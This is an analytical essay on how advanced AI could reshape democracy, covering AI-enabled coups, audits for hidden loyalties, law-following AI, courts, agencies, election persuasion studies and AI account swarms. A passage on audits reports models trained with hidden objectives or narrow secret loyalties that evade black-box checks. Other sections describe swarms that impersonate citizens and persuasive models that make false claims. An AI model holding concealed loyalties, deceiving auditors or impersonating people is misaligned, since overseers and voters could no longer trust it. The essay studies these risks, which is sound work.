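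*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that these differences between actors are unimportant because whoever controls artificial superintelligence (ASI) can defeat any opposition. On this view, even the head of a government laboratory's training programme could seize power. This would follow if one person controlled the system, no rival had anything comparable, and the system could quickly get physical force, but it is doubtful that all three would hold at once. Someone whose colleagues found out after a week, for example, would have much less time to get that force than someone who kept control for a year.

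As a commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* points out, AI that plotters couldn't control would endanger them, just as it would endanger a repressive ruler. This should deter careful plotters for now, but better methods of controlling AI would remove the deterrent.

### Remedies, and how far they have got

Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, check models for hidden loyalties, protect them from tampering, and be open about what their strongest systems can do. They want governments to require that official AI obeys the law and to ensure that no single person or company controls all of it.

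In *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three colleagues argue that AI agents should refuse illegal acts even when those acts would serve the people they work for. The law already expects this of human agents. An accountant who commits fraud for a client is still guilty of fraud, and without that rule the client could profit from crimes by paying others to commit them.

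Existing law doesn't always work well for AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that many laws depend on what a person intended, which is hard to apply to a machine, and that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI does them at great speed or scale. A police officer who reads one stranger's public posts does little damage, but an AI system that reads everyone's posts every day could make people afraid to criticise the government.

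A would-be dictator could also change the law or claim its authority. In March 1933, the German parliament gave Hitler the power to make laws without it, in a vote that excluded the Communist members at his direction. Yoon's declaration used a power that South Korea's constitution gives the president, though the court later found that he had used it unlawfully. AI soldiers that checked only whether an order had the right signature might have cleared the assembly before it voted. They would need a rule for when authority is disputed, such as taking no action against a legislature or court without another institution's approval. Such a rule would sometimes delay a legitimate response to an emergency, but that seems a small drawback.

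Audits for hidden loyalties have made some progress. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes the first test models with limited loyalties to a particular actor and reports that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss these loyalties. A government that buys AI for its police should therefore insist on access to more than the finished product.

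Companies and governments have adopted these safeguards only in part. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, take power illegitimately, as a soldier or official might. This is close to what Davidson and his co-authors asked for, but the constitution covers Anthropic's general models and not all of its specialised ones, and the company can rewrite it. California's law on frontier AI, in force since the same month, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and protects employees who report serious dangers, but it doesn't require tests for hidden loyalties. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) still calls legal alignment, the study of how to make AI law-abiding, an emerging field.

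Davidson's priority is transparency about how companies train and test their models. It takes fewer resources than the other remedies and would let outsiders judge which of the others are needed. METR's 2026 assessment of Anthropic shows that a company can let outside evaluators see sensitive records, though METR was studying the speed of research, not whom the models serve.

### Could one country dominate the others?

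*AGI and the structural foundations of democracy and the rule-based international order* (2026), a LessWrong post its author calls "fairly speculative", extends the argument about workers' leverage to countries. It argues that countries accept common rules partly because they need each other's trade. Maritime powers depend on trade, so they want open seas and predictable rules. Continental powers rely mainly on their own territory and resources. If AGI let one country produce nearly everything better and more cheaply at home, that country would have less reason to behave like a maritime power.

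In the standard theory of trade, even a country that is better at everything gains by importing, because its workers can't do everything at once. A country that could add AI workers whenever it wanted would be less constrained by this, though it would still run short of chips, electricity and minerals. Trade would probably continue, but on less equal terms. Suppose two economies each produce 100 and each gains 3 from trade with the other. One then grows to 1,000, and its gain from trade doubles to 6. Ending trade would now cost it 0.6% of its income, but would still cost its partner 3%. The smaller country might be no poorer, and might even benefit from cheap imports, but its threats to stop trading would have little effect.

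Davidson has raised the possibility that the United States could eventually produce 99% of world output, up from about 26% today. If its economy grew by 30% a year and the rest of the world's by 3%, it would pass half in under five years but would need about 24 years to reach 99%, much longer than most AI forecasts cover. Other countries would also have to fail to copy or buy the technology for all of that time.

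So far, rivals have caught up quickly. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Scores on Epoch's index rise by 14 points a year, so seven months amounts to about eight points, or half the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. The United States had a longer lead with the atomic bomb, holding a monopoly from 1945 to 1949, but the Soviet Union still extended its control over Eastern Europe.

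But a constant lag in months can become a growing lag in ability. If progress in both countries became ten times as fast, a seven-month lag would equal nearly six years of progress at the old pace. Once AI has automated most AI research, whether the leader's advantage grows depends on how quickly research gets harder. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* argues that the advantage can only grow, because the best AI also makes the fastest improvements, but that is too strong. In the earlier example with r at 1.2, where each doubling of software efficiency comes sooner than the last, the gap for a rival seven months behind would grow from about 1.2 doublings to 1.8 by the fifth doubling. With r at 0.7, the gap would shrink to about a third of a doubling.

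Forethought adds that the leader's power depends on how long fast progress lasts and how far it can continue without outside help. At present, progress depends heavily on other companies and countries. Advanced AI chips can't be made without machines from the Dutch company ASML, which no rival can match. Davidson estimates that TSMC in Taiwan makes about half of the world's advanced AI computing capacity. Nuclear weapons also limit what a leader could do by force. Britain and France keep nuclear weapons on submarines, and the leader would need to be very sure of finding every submarine.

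A tight international race would also make a coup at home less rewarding. *AI-enabled coups* argues that a takeover would end the race inside one country but not necessarily abroad. A new dictator with a seven-month lead would still face foreign governments with strong AI, and would have lost some of the engineers who gave him the lead.

Countries without leading AI companies have more to fear. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that they could permanently lose the ability to compete in politics and finance, though it concedes that reality may be more complicated. In a July 2026 interview, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment proposes that democratic allies build their own leading models for about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, roughly a sixth of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026. A group of rich countries could afford it but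 might still get a weaker model, and Davidson doubts that a military would accept one.

Davidson would prefer these countries to bargain for access to American systems. Under his plan, published in Forethought's newsletter, they would support the United States abroad, build a relationship with China as an alternative supplier, and threaten to redirect chips and chip-making equipment if Washington refused. Later, they would demand switches that could shut down American data centres if the United States broke its promises. Davidson thinks the switches would make conflict less likely, because Washington would know that if it cut off its allies, it would lose its own AI too. But a switch could fail or be taken over by someone who would misuse it, and a country that was already far ahead would have little reason to accept one. The plan is most likely to work while American companies still need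 Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips, and a superintelligent AI might help them do without both.

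## How would legislatures, agencies and courts change?

AI that matched people at desk work would probably change government agencies more than legislatures or courts, because agencies make millions of similar decisions a year, mostly from documents. Those decisions could become faster and more consistent, but one mistake could affect everybody in the same situation, and people might find it harder to learn why an agency refused them or who was responsible. Legislatures could draft and check bills faster but would still need time to agree on them. Courts could face far more cases than they can hear. Governments are still a long way from this. In November 2026 the United Arab Emirates was still building its AI system for lawmaking, and Albania's AI "minister" had had no clear role in awarding contracts in its first year.

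### The narrow corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) examines what would happen to government if AI performed as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks. It builds on the "narrow corridor", an idea from a 2019 book by Acemoglu and Robinson, who argue that freedom survives only while the state and society stay roughly in balance. The state needs enough power to keep order and collect taxes, while voters, the press, unions and companies need enough power to stop the state from abusing it. Acemoglu and Robinson call the result a "despotic Leviathan", after Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, when the state becomes too strong, and an "absent Leviathan" when it becomes too weak.

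AI could make the state too strong by making it easy to watch people. Most minor offences go unpunished today because officials can't look everywhere, and lawmakers have written many rules on that assumption. In 2022, for example, Tesla recalled a version of its self-driving software that rolled slowly through empty junctions instead of stopping. Human drivers often do this, and police mostly ignore it. If AI checked every camera and bank record, the same laws would become much harsher in practice. Bullock and colleagues hope this would push legislatures to repeal bad rules. That seems likely for traffic fines, which would annoy most voters, but less likely for rules that affect only benefit claimants or immigrants.

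Private actors could also use AI to avoid government oversight. A company's AI agents might set up subsidiaries and move money between them faster than a tax office could follow. Earlier technology has both helped and hindered that oversight. Electronic payments made India's cash economy easier to monitor, while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new options.

A country could leave the corridor on both sides at once if its state had too much power over poor people and too little over rich ones. The American tax system already shows a mild form of this. Its software automatically starts audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules. Black single mothers bear much of the burden. Rich people's returns are complicated and still need skilled examiners. Bullock and colleagues expect better AI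 to reduce the disparity by handling complicated returns too, but rich taxpayers' advisers would also have better AI and would probably buy it sooner than the tax office.

The corridor is a metaphor, and nobody can measure how close a country is to the edge. It is mainly useful as a reminder to ask, whenever an agency gains a new power through AI, whether citizens have gained a matching way to check it.

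### One benefit claim, from application to appeal

Bullock and colleagues look for changes in single decisions, organisations and the democratic process. A single decision is the easiest to follow. One example is the decision on a disability benefit claim from a warehouse worker who has injured his back.

| Step | With human officials | With AI at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Application | He fills in a long form and posts it | AI interviews him in his own language and completes the form within an hour |
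| Evidence | An official writes to his doctor and employer, and waits weeks for replies | AI collects existing records at once, but he may still have to wait for a medical examination |
| Decision | An official applies the rules, with some judgement of her own | AI applies one reading of the rules to every claimant, within minutes |
| Letter | A few standard paragraphs | A full explanation, which may not match what produced the decision |
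| Internal review | A colleague looks at the file again | Another AI system looks again, possibly a copy of the one that refused him |
| Appeal | He waits months to explain his case to a tribunal | AI prepares both sides' arguments and could draft the ruling |

The early steps would speed up most. Greater consistency might matter even more than speed, because human decisions can depend heavily on who makes them. *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of American asylum cases, found that a Colombian applicant in Miami had a 5% chance of success with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building.

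The reasons given in the letter are less reliable than they look. A model can write out its reasoning, but researchers are still working out how faithfully such text reflects the process behind the answer. An official's letter can also mislead, since an official who disliked the claimant wouldn't say so. But AI has the advantage that an inspector could run the claim again with a different name, age or address and see whether the result changed, which is impossible with an official who has already seen the file.

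Discretion could disappear for financial reasons. Suppose the worker missed the deadline because he was in hospital, and the rules make no exception. A kind official might accept the form anyway. Bullock and colleagues argue that older automated systems were harsh partly because they couldn't recognise special circumstances. More general AI could recognise them, but the agency would have to tell it to make exceptions. The finance ministry could then estimate what this leniency would cost across 100,000 claims, and might refuse to pay for something officials had been doing quietly for years.

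Responsibility is harder to preserve when AI makes the decisions, because an agency can discipline an official but not a model. The agency could ask an official to approve each decision, but if she approved 400 in an eight-hour day, she would have 72 seconds for each. That is too little time to read a medical file, so her approval wouldn't be a real check.

Two older systems show how badly automation can fail. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that no official had checked and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged people's yearly income across fortnights, although many had worked irregularly, and demanded that they repay benefits they had been entitled to. A royal commission condemned it in 2023. Both systems used crude rules that a capable AI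 would probably flag. But managers also chose to remove human checks and to make claimants prove their innocence, and they could make the same choices with better software.

Independent appeals would remain valuable even if AI made far fewer mistakes. Suppose officials wrongly deny 10,000 people a year money they are owed, 30% of them appeal, and an independent tribunal corrects 60% of the wrong refusals it hears. That leaves 8,200 people unpaid. Now suppose AI wrongly refuses only 5,000 and the same share appeal, but copies of the same model hear the appeals and correct just 10%, because they tend to repeat the original error. The number left unpaid would fall to 4,850, and keeping the independent tribunal would reduce it further, to 4,100. The AI's errors would also fall repeatedly on the same kind of people, such as those whose pain comes and goes, and without an independent tribunal they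 would have little hope of correction.

### Agencies: whose instructions count?

As agencies automate, power moves from the officials who meet the public to the people who design the systems. Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described this change in 2002. "Street-level" officials judged cases face to face, "screen-level" officials entered details into a program that guided them, and "system-level" agencies let software decide with few officials involved. The system-level approach has suited only work that needs little judgement, but Bullock and colleagues think AGI could extend it to nearly all agency work. An agency could run on a single system that copies itself when there is more work, or on many AI agents arranged in an ordinary hierarchy. The hierarchy would be easier to oversee if its agents kept separate records and used different models, because they could then catch each other's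 errors. A single system would let very few people control a whole agency.

Human-level AI would change what legislatures delegate. A law might promise a benefit to anyone "unable to work" and leave the agency to decide whether a bad back qualifies. Regulations, guidance and the habits of thousands of officials now settle that question, but a few lines of instructions to an AI system might replace them. If a minister deleted the instruction to give claimants the benefit of the doubt, thousands of people could lose their payments the next day without anyone outside the agency knowing why.

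Legislatures could prevent this by treating such instructions as regulations, so that an agency must publish proposed changes and consult on them before making them. Oversight might then improve. A committee could test the proposed wording on last year's claims and see who would lose, whereas now it can only guess how 5,000 officials will respond to a memo.

Albania has made the boldest claims about what AI can do in a government agency. Its AI system, Diella, began as a chatbot in January 2025, and Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a cabinet minister later that year. According to McCarthy Tétrault's *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, he promised that public procurement would become "100 percent free of corruption". Telegrafi's *Albania, the first in the region to modernize public procurement* reports that he described a process that would run mostly without people and that auditors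 could trace at every step.

Albania's AI minister, Diella, has had poor results so far. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported in September that Diella was still in development, that its role in tenders was unclear and that no named person was legally responsible for it, an issue that had reached the Constitutional Court. Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

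The accusations concern the officials, not Diella's decisions, but they point to a weakness in the plan. A common way to rig a tender is to write requirements that only one company can meet. An AI system that scored the bids perfectly would then choose that company. To prevent corruption, it would also have to check the requirements, and someone independent of the agency would have to check the AI.

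More ordinary uses have brought modest gains. By 2023 the American federal government had listed more than 1,000 uses of AI, mostly for sorting data, making forecasts and supporting officials' decisions. Bullock and colleagues found no AI agents on the list that worked independently on varied, complicated tasks. In a British trial in late 2024, 20,000 civil servants estimated that Microsoft's Copilot saved them 26 minutes a day. A separate evaluation at the Department for Business and Trade found no robust evidence that such savings made staff more productive. In another field trial, a model identified fake firms and inspectors confirmed that they didn't exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

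These trials used much weaker models than those of late 2026. But in October, OpenAI's agents still finished fewer than half of research tasks lasting two to four hours. Routine benefit claims are easier than AI research, so agents might already handle many of them well. A disputed claim with conflicting medical reports would be much harder.

### Legislatures: faster drafts, slower agreement

AI has already written at least one law. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre in Brazil unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters, and its sponsor revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had drafted it. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) describes how Albania, which hopes to join the European Union, has used AI to translate its laws and align them with EU law. AI suits this work because it involves comparing thousands of pages with a fixed standard, and lawyers can check the results.

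The UAE wants to go much further. The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* describes the original plan, in which AI would use laws, court decisions and government data to regularly propose amendments. A white paper in January 2026 proposed a "digital twin", a live model of all the country's laws and how they operate, which officials could search for gaps and contradictions. AI would draft changes within limits that people set, and officials would review the drafts. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* reports that the white paper ranks coherence and clarity above speed.

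The government still promotes the system's speed. On 20 November 2026, Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) reported that the system should make lawmaking up to 70% faster and that the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, hoped to make it available to lawmakers in 2027. The 70% is a target, and there are no measured results yet. The country has also updated 90% of its federal laws, according to WAM's *Maryam Al Hammadi* (2026), but it did so before the system was ready, so the figure doesn't show what AI can do.

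A democracy would struggle to save as much time. Suppose a bill takes a year, with three months for drafting and nine for consultation, committees and votes. If AI cut drafting time by 90%, the bill would still take more than nine months. A 70% cut to the total would leave less than four months for the whole process, and most of the saving would have to come from consultation, committees and votes, when opponents can object. The UAE can shorten those stages more easily because its Federal National Council only advises the government. Its experience could therefore show how well AI drafts laws, but would be a poor guide to how AI would work in a democratic legislature.

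AI could improve the scrutiny of bills more than their drafting. Legislators often vote on long bills they haven't had time to read. AI could find the clause on page 600 that exempts one company from a tax, and explain it to a small opposition party that can't afford lawyers. But ministers could use AI to produce longer bills and more of them. And if every party relied on the same model, they would all miss the loopholes it missed.

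Bullock and colleagues consider "digital twins" of citizens, AI proxies that would learn each person's views and take part in politics for them. They suggest that if a twin represented someone correctly in 99% of cases, that person could reasonably let it act for them when they lacked time or knowledge. Elected representatives might then mostly supervise the system.

A 1% error rate is harmless if the errors are random, but not if they favour one side. Suppose 50.4% of citizens support a bill. If 1% of all twins vote the wrong way, the errors nearly cancel and the bill still passes. If only supporters' twins make the mistake, support drops to 49.9% and the bill fails. Nobody has built twins this accurate, and even perfect ones would record only what people think now, not what they would think after hearing the other side, which is partly why legislatures hold debates.

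### Courts: more cases, and who judges them

AI would affect courts even if judges never used it. Today many people with good cases don't appeal because the process is slow and confusing. Free AI help would remove much of that obstacle. Suppose an agency refuses 200,000 claims a year and 5% of the claimants appeal, which gives the tribunal 10,000 appeals, as many as it can hear. If 20% appealed, it would receive 40,000. Even if AI helped the judges hear twice as many appeals as they do now, the backlog would grow by 20,000 a year.

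In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) imagines AI legal agents paralysing the courts with appeals by 2028, as a scenario, not a forecast. A flood of appeals would also do some good. In Britain, claimants have won well over half of the disability-benefit appeals that tribunals decided in recent years, which suggests that some people who didn't appeal were also wrongly refused. AI could also keep cases out of court. If both sides' systems predicted that the claimant would very probably win, the agency would have a strong reason to pay before the hearing, and the tribunal could spend its time on cases with uncertain outcomes.

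Evidence on AI as a judge is limited. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an invented war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to American federal judges. They varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported him. Precedent strongly influenced the model and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Someone who thinks judges should simply apply the law would prefer the model, but the judges might reply that mercy is part of their job. A single appeal can't settle that disagreement, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

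Courts have used risk scores for years, and research on them shows how far a judge's ruling can depart from a prediction. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) simulated an algorithm's bail decisions using data from New York City. They found that it could jail up to 42% fewer defendants before trial without increasing crime, which they measured mainly by missed court dates. But when Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied real sentencing in Virginia, they found no robust evidence that risk scores reduced reoffending. Judges used the scores less over time, and often gave young defendants lighter sentences than their high scores implied. The judges may have been ignoring good advice, or they may have thought that young people deserve another chance whatever the risk.

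Lawyers and judges have also trusted AI too much. Courts have received hundreds of filings that cited cases invented by AI. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings containing errors that they later traced to their staff's use of AI. Better models should make fewer such mistakes, but people might then check the output less carefully.

The courts' independence would be harder to protect than their accuracy. Courts often hear cases against the government. If the justice ministry ran the AI that drafted rulings, the ministry could influence thousands of cases by changing one instruction, without pressuring a judge. Courts would need to control their own AI systems and preferably use a different model from the one the agencies used.

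### Which branch would get the best AI?

In Marginal Revolution's *AGI and the division of powers within government*, the economist Tyler Cowen asks who in government would be allowed to use an AI that could judge policies better than analysts, plan better election campaigns and write better Supreme Court opinions. Access would raise few political problems if everyone could use the AI, but it might be expensive, or the government might restrict it for security reasons. Cowen wonders whether a president could treat it as a weapon and decide who else gets it, and whether the rival candidate would have any access. He also asks whether individual members of Congress, the central bank, state governors and small parties in a coalition would get it. Leaks would be more likely if they all had access, but limiting it to a few would make those few much more powerful.

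The executive would probably gain most from AI, because it controls classified information and has far more staff and money than the legislature or the courts. Access to AI can also be unequal within a legislature. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI assistant for each of his party's 83 members in the 140-seat parliament. McCarthy Tétrault reports that the assistants will summarise sessions and suggest replies in debates. If they work well and the opposition has nothing similar, the state will have helped give the governing party an advantage.

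How much a better model helps depends on the task. A six-month-old model might be good enough for the opposition to check a budget for errors. In an election campaign or a lawsuit, the side with the better model could win even if both models were excellent.

The United States Congress created the Congressional Budget Office in 1974 partly to correct this kind of imbalance, because it had depended on the president's staff for budget figures. A legislature could set up a similar office for AI, give every party equal access by law, and fund a separate system for the courts. But the office could use only the models that companies were free to supply, so it would be of limited help if a president had classified the best one.

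## How would elections and public debate change?

AI can already change what voters think, and in written conversation it does so better than champion debaters, so this part of the political change doesn't depend on AI reaching human level by 2030. But there is still no good evidence that AI has changed the result of an election, probably because few voters choose to talk at length with a campaign's chatbot and most of the effect fades within months. The companies behind general chatbots could have more influence than any campaign, because people already ask those chatbots about politics. AI can also help divided groups find statements they agree on. AI delegates might one day vote for people who lack the time, but a fault shared by many of them could decide a close vote.

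*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) divides AI's effects on democracy into three kinds and identifies dangers and opportunities in each. Epistemic effects concern what citizens know and how well they can judge candidates and policies. Material effects concern the practical running of elections, including voter rolls and information about polling stations. Foundational effects concern the principles behind democracy, such as equality and the accountability of leaders.

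The serious dangers to elections don't require advanced AI. In 2024 an automated phone call imitating President Biden's voice discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Activists have also used a program called EagleAI to challenge voters' registrations on weak evidence. If they filed 10,000 challenges just before a deadline, an election office with five staff would need more than eight weeks to review them at ten minutes each. The office could use AI to sort the challenges, but *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that election officials face serious obstacles to adopting it and need more money and expertise.

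### How persuasive is AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports the largest experiment on how AI affects people's beliefs. It asked 76,977 British adults how strongly they agreed with a political statement, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most then chatted with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds, for nine minutes on average, before rating the statement again. Compared with people who had no such conversation, participants moved 8.3 points towards the model's side when it was told simply to be persuasive, and 10.6 points when it was told to use facts and evidence. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of chatting with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

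Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared, added less than one point. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The researchers also made a small model that anyone can download about as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o by using a second model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. A small party or a foreign government could therefore have a very persuasive chatbot without access to the most advanced models.

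Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with people who had strong reasons to win. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In all, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations, and the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

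| Persuader | Change in opinion, compared with a chat about a non-political topic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

AI's advantage came from how fast it could write. It answered almost instantly with about 300 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 50. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The advantage might be smaller face to face, since people can talk much faster than they type. The researchers also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, which a real campaigner might do.

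AI also persuaded people to donate money, though only small amounts. After a conversation about the charity Save the Children, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Those who talked to AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who talked to professional fundraisers.

The effects shrank greatly over time. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

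*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes similar experiments that Hause Lin and colleagues ran around real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in 2024. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by two or three points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris, and Harris supporters just over two towards Trump. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the average shift was about ten points. Scientific American puts the number of participants at roughly 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland. An experiment with 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs also produced a shift of at least ten points.

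Americans had heard about Trump for years by 2024, while most people in Massachusetts had probably never thought much about psychedelics. If that explains the difference, AI would matter most in referendums, primaries and local elections, where voters know less.

### Why more persuasive AI makes more mistakes

In the 2025 study, the changes that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. Overall, about 81% of the models' claims were accurate. But when the newer version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

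Persuasiveness seems to have depended on how many claims a model made, whether or not they were true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model that must keep producing evidence may run out of accurate claims and start making inaccurate ones. A campaign that simply chose the most persuasive chatbot could therefore end up with an inaccurate one without meaning to lie.

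Voters would be unlikely to notice false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

Better models could reduce this problem, since a chatbot could make 30 claims that are all true. Some of the AI models in the 2026 study were already more accurate than the human persuaders, though others were much less accurate. But Vargiu and Nai note that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones in every country tested. Voters who relied on AI might therefore hear a less accurate case for one side.

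### Why elections might not change much

Most participants in these experiments were paid, and those in the election trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). A real campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot, and its rivals will try to win back the same people.

The effect of campaign chatbots on an election depends heavily on how many voters they reach. As a rough illustration, suppose 5% of voters talk to a campaign's chatbot the day before an American presidential election, and each becomes three percentage points more likely to vote for its candidate. The candidate's share of the vote would rise by 0.15 points and the margin over a single opponent by 0.3. That would have been too small to change the result even in Wisconsin in 2020, where Joe Biden won by about 0.6 points. If the conversations took place a month earlier and a third of the effect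 lasted, the candidate's share would rise by only 0.05 points. If each person instead shifted by ten points on the last day, it would rise by half a point, which could decide a very close race.

The American midterm elections of November 2026 were the first with heavy spending on AI-generated ads. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* reports that this spending rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) adds that over 90% of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. In Texas, Ken Paxton's campaign released an AI-generated video of his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, defacing a Bible, but Talarico won. Democrats won nationally by a wide margin, as many polls had predicted.

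The advertisements may still have had an effect, because nobody knows how the same Republicans would have done without them. But many of the videos were deliberately absurd, and a video can't answer a voter's objections, so the midterms were a poor test of the conversational AI that did well in experiments. Campaigns have reportedly begun to use AI for two-way text conversations with voters, but its effect on votes is still unknown.

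Disclosure rules may not help much. KPBS reports that about 30 states have laws on deepfakes in campaign advertisements, but some of those laws don't require a label. According to the 2026 persuasion study, earlier research found no evidence that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. Labels would still tell voters that a video is fake, which matters more as fakes improve.

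General chatbots already have the audience that a campaign struggles to find, because hundreds of millions of people use them every week. If 40% of voters asked one company's chatbot about an election, and its answers moved each of them three points toward one candidate, that candidate would gain 1.2 points overall, eight times the gain from the campaign's chatbot. Researchers could probably catch a crude bias by asking the chatbot thousands of questions. A bias that depended on what the chatbot remembered about each user would be harder to catch.

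A company might also influence voters by accident. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false accusations against Talarico from a video linked to Russia, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. People who distrust an anonymous post may well believe the same claim when an assistant they use every day repeats it.

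### Crowds of AI accounts

AI could also influence people by making an opinion look popular. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes groups of AI agents that pretend to be ordinary people online. Each account in a "swarm" keeps its own identity and memory. The accounts work towards a shared goal but write in different styles, adjust to the replies they get, and need little human supervision.

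Suppose a city is considering a charge for driving into its centre. A company that opposes the charge could run 500 accounts, some of which spend months in groups for parents, cyclists and shopkeepers, talking mostly about other things. When the consultation opens, each account objects for a different reason, and none needs to lie about the charge itself. Councillors might conclude that the whole city opposes the charge, and residents who support it might keep quiet because they think they are alone.

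The evidence that AI influence campaigns work in practice is weak. During Russia's influence operation on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposure to its posts, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Human operators ran that campaign. AI would make such a campaign cheaper and more adaptable, but it would still have to reach people. Before the 2026 midterms, three groups of accounts linked to China drew attention mainly from within their own circles, according to the analysis firm Graphika, cited by CNA. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) reports that the components of swarms are already emerging, but finds no proof that fully autonomous swarms are in wide use.

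A swarm could do harm without changing anyone's mind. It could abuse a journalist or a candidate so persistently that she gives up public life. It could also fill the web with invented stories so that future AI models learn them. Schroeder and colleagues think a network of pro-Russian websites is already trying this, because the sites have few human readers and repeat the same articles across hundreds of domains.

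Schroeder and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that coordinate in suspicious ways, because this doesn't require platforms to judge whether a post is true. But real campaigners also coordinate, and AI accounts can learn to imitate them. Stronger checks that each account belongs to a person would help more, but could expose dissidents who depend on anonymity. Schroeder and colleagues favour allowing verified but anonymous accounts, for which a trusted organisation might confirm that someone is a real person without telling the platform who they are.

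### How the Habermas Machine finds common ground

The same skill with language can help people agree. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from free discussion among equals. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, described it in *Science* in 2024. If a small group of residents used it to discuss the city's driving charge, it would work like this:

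1. Each resident privately writes what she thinks of the charge and why.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each resident would rank the drafts, based on what she wrote.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings and picks the draft that would do best in head-to-head votes against the others.
5. The residents read the chosen statement, rate it and write criticisms.
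6. The system drafts new versions that take account of the criticisms, and picks one in the same way. The residents then compare the new statement with the first.

Without the round of criticism, a majority could get its favourite draft every time. If one resident in five objects that the charge would hurt nurses on night shifts, the revised statement might support the charge but exempt those nurses. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

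The researchers' trials involved 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were often less divided afterwards. The results were similar in an online citizens' assembly representative of the British population.

A preference of 56% is modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The main benefit would be scale, since AI could work with thousands of groups at once, while a professional can work with only a few a week. The language model behind the system dates from 2022, so this too is possible well before parity.

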